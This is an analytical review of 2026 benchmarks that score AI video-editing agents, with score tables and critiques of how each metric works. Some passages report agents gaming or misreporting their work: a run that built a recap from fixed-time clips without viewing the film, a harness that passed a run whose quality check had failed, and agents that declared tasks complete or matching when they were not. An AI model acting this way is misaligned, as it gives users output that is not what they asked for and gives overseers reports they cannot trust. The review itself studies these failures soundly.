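Timeline faults have different scoring rules. For filler words, false sentences and repeated frames, the agent earns points for reporting the right time ranges, but only if its video matches its report. For swapped shots, the code compares the whole video with the original by PSNR and penalizes the agent if the length is off by more than 10%.

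The Formula 1 repair described at the start, in which the agent exchanged two neighboring stretches of a race, was a swapped-shot task. The cuts had to be precise because PSNR compares the repaired video with the original frame by frame. If the agent had placed the middle cut a few frames late, both stretches would have been out of step with the original for more than 37 seconds. Few viewers would have noticed, but fast-moving cars would have been in slightly different places in each of those frames, which lowers PSNR.

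Yu and colleagues describe a similar repair, in which GPT-5.6-sol detected that the dialogue in a video about a car did not follow logically. It used a timed transcript and individual frames to find two misplaced 60-frame shots, then swapped them. The repaired video had no measurable difference from the reference video.

In repairs like these, finding the fault is nearly all the work, and a single command then fixes it. A person can often hear or see noise or blur at once, but removing it takes specialized tools and judgment, and some of the original detail may already be gone.

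Cao and colleagues separated finding a fault from repairing it by telling the five best agents where the fault was, which raised their average score by 13 points. Finding faults was a problem, since in many failed runs the agent exported a valid video but had edited the wrong part of it, often more than 15 seconds away from the fault. Without the hint, the best agent in May, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 30, so the five agents averaged at most 43 with it. Human editors scored 88, so the hint closed less than a quarter of the gap. The researchers attribute the rest to operations such as color grading and audio restoration. The gain probably varied widely between tasks, because knowing the location should almost solve a filler-word task but help much less with an echo.

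### How the family scores changed from May to November 2026

In May, GPT-5.5 was the best model in all three families, though not always in the same harness. Newer models have since improved on its results. *Crayotter* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for GPT-5.6-sol in August, and Yu and colleagues add scores for Claude Fable 5 in November. They also tested both models with VIVID, their tools for inspecting footage, saving the agent's observations and checking its output.

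| Agent | Published (2026) | Assembly | Sequencing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | May | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | May | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | May | 18 | 29 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | May | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | August | 48 | 33 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | November | 46 | 23 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex with VIVID | November | 77 | 58 | 43 |
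| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with VIVID | November | 66 | 59 | 37 |

In Assembly, the best agent scored 77, close to the human editors' 81. It filled about 85% of slots correctly, compared with 87% for the humans. The whole family has only about 72 slots, so each is worth about two points and the gap is about two slots. The humans also did only some of the tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that they are better.

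Sequencing has improved a great deal too, but the best agent is still 31 points behind the humans. Weaker models score especially low on sequencing tasks. Yan and colleagues report scores of 6 for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode and 3 for Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI, Google's harness. These scores are low partly because the scoring formula gives most poor orders a score close to zero.

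Yan and colleagues trained a small model on 54 editing tasks of their own. Its AgenticVBench scores improved less in Sequencing (from 0.8 to 7.9) than in Assembly (from 0 to 14) or Repair (from 1.2 to 15.2).

Better tools have improved repair scores the least. VIVID added four points to GPT-5.6-sol's score and six to Claude Fable 5's, and GPT-5.5 in OpenCode scored 27 with and without it. This fits what happened when Cao and colleagues told agents where the fault was. Better inspection helps an agent find a fault or choose between clips, but it doesn't give the agent a better way to fix a fault such as an echo.

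These family scores may already be out of date. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a report on Alibaba's models published in September, gives Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code an average of 45.0 across the benchmark, above the 38.4 of GPT-5.6-sol in Codex. Yu and colleagues also don't list a result for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Overall averages are also harder to compare than family scores, because researchers calculate them in two ways. The benchmark's website gives averages that weight the four families equally. Yu and colleagues report an average of 58.6 for GPT-5.6-sol with VIVID, which matches a calculation that weights all 100 tasks equally, so the 36 Repurpose tasks together count twice as much as the 18 Repair tasks. Calculated that way, the model's average without VIVID would be about 37 instead of 38.4, and the gain from VIVID would be slightly larger than the reported 20.2 points.

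## Tasks with an open brief: from source footage to a finished edit

An open brief describes the video a client wants but leaves the choice of shots to the editor. Two good editors with the same brief and footage will make different videos, and the client might be happy with either. Benchmark builders can still test requirements that every acceptable edit has to meet, such as a length of 60 seconds or the use of a supplied voice-over. But unlike the shuffled shots task in AgenticVBench, an open brief has no single correct edit to measure an agent's work against. An edit can meet every requirement and still be dull or confusing, so Gupta and colleagues regard requirement tests as necessary but not enough to establish quality.

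Some briefs leave much more open than others. In AgenticVBench the agent shortens one finished video, while in Timeline-Bench it starts from raw production material. *WeVisCut* (Mu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the whole narration in advance, leaving only the pictures, graphics and music open.

### Shortening one long video

Repurpose is AgenticVBench's largest task family, with 36 tasks. The agent gets a video between four minutes and three hours long and has to turn it into a short video that stands on its own, such as a recap, trailer, teaser or social clip. The brief summarizes the source video and names the audience and the platform. It describes the tone, mood and pacing the client wants and gives a few creative directions. It also sets hard requirements for the running time, aspect ratio, file format and sound.

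Cao and colleagues chose four types of source video because each poses a different editorial problem. The edit of a talk has to preserve its argument, and cutting a premise may leave the conclusion unsupported. The edit of a short narrative film has to preserve its plot and emotional continuity. In a sports broadcast, the editor has to follow the action and often reframe it, since a vertical crop of a wide shot can easily lose the ball. In a music performance, the cuts have to fit the rhythm.

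In May 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, averaged 0.30 on these tasks, against 0.95 for human editors, the widest gap of any task family. Each task is scored on about 30 yes-or-no questions. For each task in the human sample, three film students made separate edits, and the human score is the median of their three scores. Trained students can therefore do nearly everything on the checklist, though their edits weren't necessarily excellent. Cao and colleagues say that a professional studio with unlimited time might do better.

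Agents have improved since then. The overall averages that Yu and colleagues published in November imply a Repurpose score of about 34 out of 100 for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, and about 58 with VIVID. The comparison with May is rough because Cao and colleagues used human graders for their own results but provide a model grader for later users.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether agents do badly because they don't understand the source video. For *KNEAD*, the comedy about a housewife and alien possession, they gave agents an editor's notes on what happens in each scene and how the scenes connect. The notes raised the score by 23 points. They conclude that understanding long videos is the main obstacle. They say the notes helped most with films that have a complicated logic, such as *Mulholland Drive*, whose story is told out of order, but they give no figures for those films.

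The 23 points come from a single film, which is 6 minutes and 20 seconds long according to the log of one run. An agent can look at that much footage with fairly little compute, so following the plot may be a bigger problem than length. Part of the editing may also have been done in the notes, because someone who writes down the events of a film and how they connect has already picked out much of what a recap needs.

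### Complete assignments in Timeline-Bench

Timeline-Bench's 56 assignments come from three sources. Gupta and colleagues bought 11 project packages from EditStock and took 15 public editing exercises from Cinestudy. They commissioned the other 30 from a professional video-editing agency, which supplied the raw footage and finished edits. Half of the commissioned projects are commercials, and half are short vertical videos labeled UGC (user-generated content).

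| Collection | Tasks | Total footage | Median footage per task | Median reference edit | Allowed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditStock | 11 | 18.8 hours | 69.5 minutes | 67 seconds | 29–305 seconds |
| Cinestudy | 15 | 10.3 hours | 27.0 minutes | 111 seconds | 35–315 seconds |
| Commercial | 15 | 2.4 hours | 9.6 minutes | 63 seconds | 44–125 seconds |
| UGC | 15 | 1.4 hours | 5.7 minutes | 39 seconds | 25–55 seconds |

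The footage totals about 33 hours, but the 30 commissioned tasks account for less than four hours of it. A typical EditStock task has 57 minutes of footage for every finished minute, so much of the work is finding the right material. A typical UGC task has about eight minutes of footage per finished minute. Its difficulty lies more in finishing, because every UGC task requires captions, color matching and reframing for a vertical screen, a combination almost no other task requires.

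A professional editor picked the Cinestudy reference edits from submissions linked in the comments on the public project pages, so an agent with internet access could in principle find them. The briefs forbid this, and Gupta and colleagues searched the logs of all 896 runs and found no downloaded web page and no access to a reference edit.

The researchers also labeled each assignment with the editing skills it requires, from a list of 16. A typical assignment needs seven, with a range of one to ten. Nearly all (53) involve following a script, 30 require the editor to choose between takes, 20 need sound effects and seven need visual effects composited into the picture. Two Claude models did the labeling independently and had to quote evidence for each label from the brief or the inventory of materials. They agreed on 92.7% of the decisions, and a third pass settled the rest. A skill counts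 only if the brief asks for it or the material makes it unavoidable, so an editor may use more skills than the labels show.

Two of the assignments show how different the work can be. *Klug Brand Story* asks for a 60-second commercial built on interviews, from about four hours of dailies (the unedited footage from each day of a shoot). This means discarding more than 99% of the footage. The editor has to build the story from sentences in different parts of the interviews that make sense together. A transcript helps an agent a great deal because the agent can search the speech as text, but it doesn't show whether a speaker sounded sincere or coughed at the end of a good sentence.

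*Beauty of Delhi*, the travel commercial made almost entirely from photographs, has the opposite problem. An agent could survey the material fairly easily by looking through all 603 pictures on a few dozen contact sheets, but almost nothing in it moves, so the editor has to create the movement. Gupta and colleagues list quick sequences of stills, photographs held on screen, and a crop that travels slowly across a picture as ways to do this. A transcript doesn't help with any of these, and the result depends heavily on timing.

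### What code can test

Each task has four delivery tests, which check that the file exists and that its picture format, length and soundtrack match the brief. Six content tests, the same for every task, then reject edits with gross defects.

| Content test | An edit fails if |
|---|---|
| Mostly silent | more than 50% of it is silent, or it has no soundtrack |
| Mostly frozen | the picture is frozen for more than 60% of the running time |
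| Repeated footage | it shows more than one second of footage twice |
| Dead air | a silence within it lasts more than five seconds |
| Channel imbalance | the left and right channels differ by more than 6 decibels |
| Cut-off faces | the frame edge cuts a face in more than 30% of the frames that contain one |

Some of these limits are much stricter than others. An edit can be silent for almost half its length, but it fails if it repeats two seconds of footage. That would exclude a flashback to an earlier shot, which is common in drama. The five-second limit would exclude a long pause with no sound. All 56 reference edits pass all six tests, but an agent that made a different, defensible choice could still fail. A lazy version of *Beauty of Delhi* that only shows one motionless photograph after another could also fail the frozen-picture test.

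The remaining 180 tests depend on the brief. Each task has between one and six of them, and code decides 153 of the 180. To establish what is in the edit, the code first matches the pictures and sound to the source files, reads any text on the screen and transcribes the speech with Whisper. Each test then checks one fact, for example that someone speaks a required line, that the supplied voice-over is audible or that certain clips appear in the order set out in the brief.

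The other 27 brief tests check for visible content that the code can't recognize. Gupta and colleagues put these to three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two of the three have to agree. Every question is yes-or-no and answerable from the picture alone, and none is about quality. However, Gemini receives the video, while GPT-6 Astra receives one frame per second and Claude receives up to three per second from the relevant part. GPT-6 Astra could therefore miss a logo that appears for half a second.

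Agents usually pass these tests. Of the 863 videos they delivered, 762 passed every brief test and only six failed a delivery test.

### From a brief to a set of tests

The task of making a recap of *KNEAD* shows where testing stops. It calls for a 60-second MP4 file with one voice-over, music and a title card. Like the other Repurpose briefs, it also has to convey the tone, mood and pacing the client wants. AgenticVBench uses code only for the format and leaves the rest to human graders. Timeline-Bench's methods would let code go further:

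| Demand | What code could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, MP4 | Length and file format | Nothing |
| Voice-over | Speech in the transcript | Whether the narration is true to the film |
| Music | Sound between and beneath the speech | Whether it suits the film |
| Title card | The word "KNEAD" on the screen | Whether it looks good and comes at the right moment |
| Recap of the story | Clips from chosen scenes, in a given order | Whether a viewer can follow the story |
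| Tone, mood and pacing | Number of cuts per minute, at most | Almost everything |

The story is the hardest requirement to test with code. A test could require a clip from the scene in which the alien takes over. This would catch a recap that missed the point of the film, but it would also reject a good recap that covered the takeover in the narration and showed only its effects. Requiring more scenes would catch more bad recaps but also reject more good ones. Timeline-Bench avoids much of this problem by testing only what the brief explicitly requires.

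In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro made this recap from clips cut at fixed times, without looking at the film. That run would do well on all the checks that don't involve the story, and it would probably pass Timeline-Bench's content tests too. The narration and the three-note chord lasted the whole minute, so the edit had no long silences, and the clips came from different parts of the film. Someone would have to watch the recap or read the log to find out that the agent had chosen the clips by timestamp.

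### Building a video around a fixed narration

Mu and colleagues, at Tencent's WeChat and Xidian University, give the agent a less open brief. It receives a finished script, an aspect ratio, a range of permitted lengths and sometimes a collection of footage. It has to turn the script into speech, find pictures for each part, add graphics and music, and export the video, without changing the script's wording. It also submits a log of its tool calls and a shot plan that states what each shot shows, how long it lasts and which words it covers. The format suits explanatory videos on subjects such as science or history. Because the script is finished, the agent doesn't have to decide what the video will say and in what order, which is the hardest part of an assignment like *Klug Brand Story*.

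WeVisCut is also the name of the researchers' system, which combines a harness with a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, that they trained for this task. They started from 3,750 finished videos with narration from the Chinese site Bilibili. A finished video doesn't show what its editor did, so they worked backward from each one to a plan that links sentences to shots. They then carried out the plan with their own tools and recorded every call, result and repair, which produced 134,771 training examples. They trained the model first on these examples, then in the harness with corrections from a larger model, and finally with rewards for decisions that led to better results.

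To measure progress, Mu and colleagues built 100 tasks from videos they had kept out of the training data. They score the results from 0 to 100 on five metrics:

- Script fidelity compares the claims in the spoken narration with those in the script. The share of the script's claims that survive counts for 40%, the share of spoken claims that the script supports for 35%, and their order for 25%.
- Picture match depends on a model judge, Claude Opus 5, which looks at four frames from each shot and the words spoken over them. It gives a grade from 1 to 4, where 2 means generic pictures on the right topic and 4 means that everything central in the narration is visible. A 1 becomes a score of 0 and a 4 becomes 100.
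- Plan realization compares the video with the agent's own shot plan. Having all the shots counts for 30%, their durations for 40% and their order for 30%. A shot planned at ten seconds that runs for seven gets 0.37 out of 1 for duration.
- Consistency is 60% for keeping the shots in the last third of the video in as good a state as those in the first third, and 40% for not reusing footage.
- Delivery is the share of tasks that end in a playable video. The video must reach at least half its planned length, with speech for at least half the planned narration time.

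The October 2026 results are averages over five runs of the whole benchmark. The first four rows compare models in WeVisCut's harness. The last two rows show other editing systems, Crayotter (from Yan and colleagues) and VideoAgent, which use their own tools.

| System | Script | Picture match | Plan | Consistency | Delivery | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 69.8 | 59.2 | 79.5 | 93.7 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
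| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 66.5 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 90.3 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.1 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| WeVisCut | 88.4 | 74.6 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Crayotter | 81.6 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 84.9 |
| VideoAgent | 78.4 | 65.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training raised the small model's mean by 16 points, leaving it effectively tied with Claude Opus 5. The two differ by at most 1.3 points on any metric, and WeVisCut's scores vary by about two points from run to run on most metrics. But WeVisCut's model generated only 2,377 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each minute of finished video, compared with 78,763 for Claude Opus 5. The whole WeVisCut system cost about $0.09 per finished minute, compared with $0.97 for Crayotter and $0.58 for VideoAgent.

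Most of the metrics behind the mean of 90.5 measure something other than good editing, so the score doesn't show that the editing is close to perfect. The agent isn't allowed to change the script, so a program that simply read it aloud should get nearly full marks for script fidelity. An agent that makes a dull plan and follows it exactly gets 100 for plan realization. A video that is equally mediocre from start to finish loses no points for consistency, as long as it doesn't reuse footage and its first third meets a minimum standard.

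The consistency average must also leave out many failed tasks, which inflates the scores of unreliable systems. Before training, the model delivered an acceptable video in only 70.4% of tasks, so it could not have averaged 93.7 for consistency if each failure had counted as zero.

Picture match is the measure closest to an editor's judgment, and it has the lowest scores. WeVisCut's 74.6 corresponds to an average grade of 3.2, a little above the grade for a shot with the right subject and scene but one important detail missing. Claude Opus 5 grades the shots and is also one of the competitors, so it may favor its own choices. The researchers' protocol has a second model regrade the shots, but they report no figure for how well the two agree.

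Three human raters also watched the videos from WeVisCut, Crayotter and VideoAgent without knowing which system had made them. On a scale of 1 to 5, their overall preference averaged 4.56 for WeVisCut, 3.48 for Crayotter and 3.46 for VideoAgent. These ratings are better evidence that people like WeVisCut's videos than any of the automatic scores. But the raters saw none of Claude Opus 5's videos, so the automatic metrics are the only evidence that it ties with WeVisCut. The benchmark's scripts all come from finished videos, which Mu and colleagues could have included in either comparison. They did not, so their results can't show how close any of the systems comes to a human editor.

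In one logged WeVisCut run, a video counted as delivered without passing a quality check. The agent planned 30 shots for a script about aircraft, collected footage and speech for them, and made graphics for 16. A quality check then failed all 30. The agent revised the plan and redid the graphics, but the next two checks took zero seconds because they repeated the stored result. When the agent reached the limit on repairs, the harness treated the current quality as passing.

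The agent then tried to join the shots, but the harness rejected the command because none of them had been rendered and there was no music. The missing renders partly explained the trouble with the quality check, which included qualities that only a rendered shot can have. The agent rendered the shots, found three pieces of music and ran the command again, this time successfully. The run took 16 tool calls and 31 minutes and produced a 395-second video. The agent never ran the quality check on the rendered shots.

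## Checking the project file or the working steps as well as the final video

Timeline-Bench's code analyzes the finished video to work out what it contains. This can establish that someone speaks a required line, but it gets harder as the requirement gets more exact. *FrontierVideo* gives the example of a product reveal in which a cover must slide off before the camera shows the part underneath, and a label must stay on screen until the next cut. It argues that a finished video is weak evidence about its parts, because the video may still look right overall if the cover opens a second late.

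A frame-by-frame comparison of a render with a reference produces a single similarity score, which doesn't identify the element that went wrong. Common measures of this kind also reward good-looking frames more than correct movement. A model judge could in principle name the faulty element, but current models are unreliable at perceiving the order of events and exact movement, such as the path of a camera. In earlier research that the paper cites, automatic judges struggled to tell generated videos from copies with the frames reordered.

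An evaluator can require the agent to submit the project that produced the video, then run the project and measure the objects in it. Another option is to check what the agent does in the editing program as it works, as Hu and colleagues do in CutVerse.

### Running the project behind the video

In FrontierVideo, a project is a program that draws the video. Most projects use Remotion, a tool for making videos with web page code, and the camera tasks use Blender, a free 3D program. An evaluator can run the project and read, for example, a title's position at 2.5 seconds directly instead of estimating it from pixels.

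The benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 in each of five categories:

| Category | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Recreation | Reference video and a list of its objects | Rebuild the text and graphics in code |
| Footage Editing | Reference video and the images, graphics and fonts in it | Crop, layer, place and time the supplied material |
| Motion Fusion | Reference video, usually with a list of objects | Make several objects move and interact correctly |
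| 3D Camerawork | Reference video and a finished 3D scene | Program the camera |
| Script Realization | Screenplay, sometimes with a soundtrack | Make a complete film |

In the first four categories, the agent must copy specified features of the reference video, so the benchmark provides that video, though not the project used to make it.

The name Footage Editing is misleading, because the "footage" consists of still images, vector graphics and fonts, and no task involves cutting video clips. Sound doesn't count toward the score in any category. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could handle an assignment like *Klug Brand Story*, where most of the work is choosing sentences from hours of interviews.

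Two agents can draw the same title with different code, so the evaluator needs a way to find it in both projects. A public list gives every scored object a fixed ID. In the *autumn-post* task, for example, the IDs include `stamps.group` and `mailbox.assembly`. The agent also receives five frames of the reference video with one object outlined in each. It has to attach each ID to whatever its program draws for that object, and an ID attached to nothing visible earns no credit. In Footage Editing, the evaluator also identifies each supplied file by a digital fingerprint, so a lookalike image doesn't count. The agent can see which objects are scored, but not the correct values, tolerances or weights.

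The evaluator then runs the agent's project and the reference project and compares the measurements from each. The score comes from the running project, so an agent can't raise it by submitting a good video that its project can't produce. The evaluator can still use the submitted video to diagnose problems.

Script Realization is graded differently because a screenplay has no single correct film. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers yes-or-no questions about clips from a render of the agent's project, 1,867 for each agent across the 20 tasks. For example, one question about the film *Cat & Coffee* is whether the cat jumps onto the left side of the table at around 12 seconds. The team has not yet run its planned comparison of the judge with human graders, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

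### From a 12-pixel error to a task score

Scoring begins with a presence gate. If a required object is missing, every check on it scores zero and still counts toward the average. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by leaving out whatever was hard to draw. *VideoRSI* (2026) describes a similar verifier, which runs a program and records the positions of its objects and camera. It separately compares how fully each video carries out the request, because a video with less in it has fewer chances to break a rule.

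The checks fall into four groups. Suppose that a logo should appear at the upper left at 2 seconds, then move right and fade out by 3 seconds:

- Appearance covers its shape and colors.
- Spatial covers its starting position and size.
- Timing covers when it appears and how long it stays.
- Dynamics covers the movement and the fade.

Most numerical checks give partial credit, which falls in a straight line as the error grows:

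credit = 100 × (1 − error / limit)

If the limit is 24 pixels, an error of 12 pixels scores 50, an error of 18 scores 25, and an error of 24 or more scores 0. Some checks also deduct nothing for a small error. For camera direction, an error of up to 0.05 degrees gets full credit and an error of 5 degrees gets none.

A requirement normally has a weight of 1. Its weight is 2 if it is central to the video or hard to produce, and 3 if it is both. Central objects are those that take up the most screen area over time, with a cap so that a large background doesn't dominate. The benchmark sets the weights from the reference before any submission is examined.

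The task score is the weighted average of the requirement scores. If four requirements have weights of 2, 1, 2 and 1 and earn 100, 50, 75 and 0, the task score is (200 + 50 + 150 + 0) / 6 = 66.7. If the first requirement's object were missing, its score would fall from 100 to 0 and the task score would drop to 33.3.

The builders chose the limits, which are not estimates of what viewers notice. A position score of 50 means the error was half the limit, but the difference on screen might be obvious or invisible.

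### What seven agents could copy in November 2026

Each agent had six hours per task and one attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the other models in Claude Code.

| Model | Overall | Script | Visual | Camera | Footage | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 60.7 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4 | 71.7 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 21.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 38.7 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 50.9 | 17.9 |
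| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.8 | 63.9 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 29.0 | 59.6 | 31.6 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.8 | 58.0 | 32.4 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| Step 5 Preview | 26.8 | 45.2 | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

The top three places look secure because they stayed the same in all 10,000 recalculations with randomly resampled copying tasks. The last four agents are too close to rank.

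Motion Fusion was the hardest category for every agent, and none scored 50 or higher on any of its 20 tasks. In one reference video, *Fireball*, glass bursts into a room, but the windows stay intact in Claude Opus 5.5's version.

Objects that earned no credit account for 80% of the lost points in Footage Editing, 52% in Motion Fusion, 19% in Visual Recreation and 7% in 3D Camerawork. *FrontierVideo* treats these as objects the agents missed entirely, which is probably right for most of them. But the calculation also includes runs that got zero for breaking a submission rule, and an object could be on screen and still fail every check.

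The camera results show a different problem. The five weaker agents scored 44 to 49 on Dynamics but only 0.2 to 1.2 on Spatial, so they roughly reproduced the camera's movement but from the wrong place or in the wrong direction. Strict error limits may explain some of these near-zero scores. In a shot 40 degrees wide, a 5-degree error shifts the picture by about an eighth of its width, so a camera could score zero for direction and still show its subject. Other errors were serious. In *Zero-Day Drone Race*, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed the camera at machinery and left the drones out of the frame.

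Longer videos were not clearly harder. Running time and the number of shots correlated at most weakly with scores in every category. In Footage Editing, the number of objects had a somewhat stronger correlation with scores (−0.40).

Every agent scored higher on Script Realization than on its average for the copying tasks. A yes-or-no question about a clip is a looser test than a measurement in pixels, so the higher scores don't show that making a film from a screenplay is easier than copying one. The rankings also differ, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third on screenplays but sixth on copying.

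### When a high total hides a bad picture

A total score computed from the project file may not reflect what a viewer would see. FrontierVideo widened the camera's view in the reference project for a Motion Fusion task about Apollo 11, so that everything in the main picture appeared about half as large. The total only fell from 100 to 95.46, because the objects kept their correct places and movements in 3D space, while the framing score fell from 100 to 21.94. Publishing the framing score next to the total would expose the error, although FrontierVideo has not yet compared that score with human judgments.

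Earlier versions of the scoring had worse gaps. In one task, a project in which every object stood still scored 99.37, apparently because the camera moved correctly. In another, a project scored 100 for its properties, even though its frames matched the reference less closely than the untouched starter project's frames did. The team now tests the checks with deliberate faults and, where applicable, with blank and frozen projects. Some tasks still don't score the background.

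*VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) scores both the Blender scene an agent builds and the video rendered from it. In each of its 242 tasks, the agent writes Blender code that builds a rough gray version of a scene, with people, movement, cameras and cuts. It works from a script, photographs, an opening frame or a reference video. Filmmakers use such mock-ups to plan shots, and some video generators can turn them into realistic footage.

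The benchmark's code reruns the agent's program and checks the scene against hidden facts, for example that a person stops walking between 3.9 and 4.9 seconds. A model judge, Gemini 4, then watches the video. It first describes what it sees without reading the brief, then rates whether the things that passed the code's checks are recognizable. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

In one task, a car was in the frame and turning at the right time, so it passed the code's checks, but on screen it was a tiny dot. Overall, only 36% of the required events passed the code's checks and were clear on screen. Another 31% passed the checks, but the judge confirmed them only in part or rejected them. A score based on the project alone would have counted 67% of events as done instead of 36%.

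The paper also gives an example of the opposite error. An agent had to film riders at eye level but filmed them from high above, and the judge still gave the video 95.5. This is weaker evidence against model judges than it seems, because none of the judge's questions were about camera height. They covered only facts that had already passed the code's checks, and the judge's instructions left camera placement to the code.

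In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 77.7, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 76.1, Gemini 4 Argon with 75.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 74.1. All 11 agents tended to replace unusual requests with common ones. They turned 66% of the reference's low-angle shots into eye-level shots, and reproduced only 4% of the shots in which the camera circled a subject. By comparison, they got 9% of eye-level shots wrong.

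The agents looked at their work, viewing 13 to 40 images per run on average. But after Chen and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, the runs with the most viewing scored less than a point higher than those with the least. When an agent said its video matched the reference, the camera angles were wrong about as often as in other runs.

### Checking the steps in CutVerse

In CutVerse, agents work in professional programs such as Premiere Pro, After Effects, Photoshop and DaVinci Resolve. Hu and colleagues count seven applications, although one of their tables lists eight. Each task starts from a saved Windows state with the same files open. The agent sees only screenshots and can only click, drag, scroll, type and press keys.

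Most such programs don't let outside software read a project's state, so the researchers check the steps instead. Ten professionals recorded themselves doing the 186 tasks, and software divided the recordings into 631 milestones, about three or four per task. A language model then compared screenshots from before and after each action and wrote questions about the changes. The professionals corrected these questions.

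One task is to add a transition between two clips. Its milestones are to find the right effects panel, drag the "Cross Dissolve" effect onto the join between the clips, and set "Edge Feather" to 71. A model judge looks at screenshots from the agent's run and answers questions such as whether the slider shows 71.

To test the judge, Hu and colleagues had professionals assess 300 runs. The professionals agreed with GPT-5.4 98.3% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.6 99% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can read a slider or recognize a progress bar, but not that it can judge an edit, because the published sample questions are about the state of the program and not about how the video looks or sounds to an audience.

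The results from May 2026 include five models. The two best did as follows on the four kinds of task that involve actual editing:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: milestones | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks | Gemini 3 Flash: milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline editing | 60.0% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 53.8% |
| Effects and visual tuning | 58.6% | 53.7% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Audio and rhythm | 33.3% | 92.9% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
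| Masking and tracking | 28.6% | 64.9% | 38.1% | 60.5% |

Masking means isolating part of the picture, and tracking means making an effect follow something that moves.

Hu and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out individual steps but often fail to complete the whole edit. Their main example is audio, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 92.9% of the milestones but completed only 33.3% of the tasks.

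That row is less reliable than it looks. The percentages for all five models fit a group of six tasks with 14 milestones in total, although another table in the paper counts 23 audio tasks. If so, Claude passed 13 of the 14 milestones but completed only two of the six tasks. According to the paper, a task fails if any of its milestones fails, so the one missed milestone can explain only one of the four failed tasks. Either task success also depends on something the milestone questions don't cover, or the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

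The gap reverses in timeline editing, where all five models did better on tasks than on milestones. This can happen when agents complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, since a long task contributes more milestones to the average. The masking row is stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion because it seems to cover about 21 tasks and all five models show the gap.

### What CutVerse's 36% measures

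The paper's abstract gives a task success rate of 36.0%, but the overall averages in its tables range from 44.1% to 68.3%. The abstract's figure almost certainly covers only the editing tasks, because the five models' editing scores average 36.0%. The higher averages cover all 186 tasks, including opening a program, importing files and exporting. Every model completed all the tasks that involved running an AI generator.

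Hu and colleagues also use a stricter measure, execution accuracy, which is 9 to 15 points lower than the completion rate. They attribute the difference to agents that declared a task complete without meeting its exact requirements.

| Figure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tasks only | 45.1% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
| All tasks, completion rate | 68.3% | 67.2% | 55.9% |
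| All tasks, execution accuracy | 56.7% | 58.1% | 44.0% |

The 36.0% editing figure gives each of the four kinds of task equal weight, so about six audio tasks count as much as roughly 29 effects tasks. It also averages strong models with weak ones. The best agent's figure in May 2026 was 50.4%.

### Four ways agents went wrong on the screen

Hu and colleagues also looked through the runs and describe four recurring failures:

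- Agents didn't recognize specialized tools. They found buttons with text labels or familiar icons, but missed unlabeled ones in a crowded toolbar.
- They clicked or dragged in slightly the wrong place. On a timeline, missing by a few pixels can mean trimming the wrong frame or grabbing the wrong clip.
- They lost sight of the whole project. In one run, the agent was zoomed in on part of a timeline and took clips outside the view to be missing. It dragged them in again and created duplicates.
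- They repeated actions that had no visible effect. When a click changed nothing obvious on the screen, the agent kept clicking until it was stuck in a loop.

The researchers don't report how often each failure occurred, and the test conditions may have contributed to some of them. Claude's harness reduced every screenshot to 1280 by 720 pixels, which makes small icons harder to read. It also gave Claude no way to hold down a key while using the mouse, which editors often do to zoom. Hu and colleagues link the loss of overview to this limitation. Better models alone may not fix failures caused by the set of available actions.

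### What these checks require of the agent

All three benchmarks get more precise evidence by restricting how the agent works. An agent that copied a FrontierVideo reference perfectly with ffmpeg would get no credit, because the evaluator requires a Remotion or Blender project with the right IDs. The camera tasks also reject code that lists the camera's position frame by frame, and they limit the number of fixed points along its path. These rules are meant to make agents program a movement instead of tracing it. But visual effects artists routinely work with frame-by-frame camera data, so banning it excludes a legitimate method.

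There is good reason to require a project file as well as the final video, because a client who wants to change a price in a title next month needs a version they can edit. FrontierVideo partly enforces this by requiring text to stay editable, but it doesn't score how easy the project is to revise.

Unfamiliarity with the required tools could also explain low scores, though VibePrevisBench offers some evidence against this. Its agents often called Blender functions that the current version no longer has, but runs with these errors scored about the same as runs without them because the agents corrected the calls. The corrections took time, and agents had four hours per task, so the result might be different under a tight limit.

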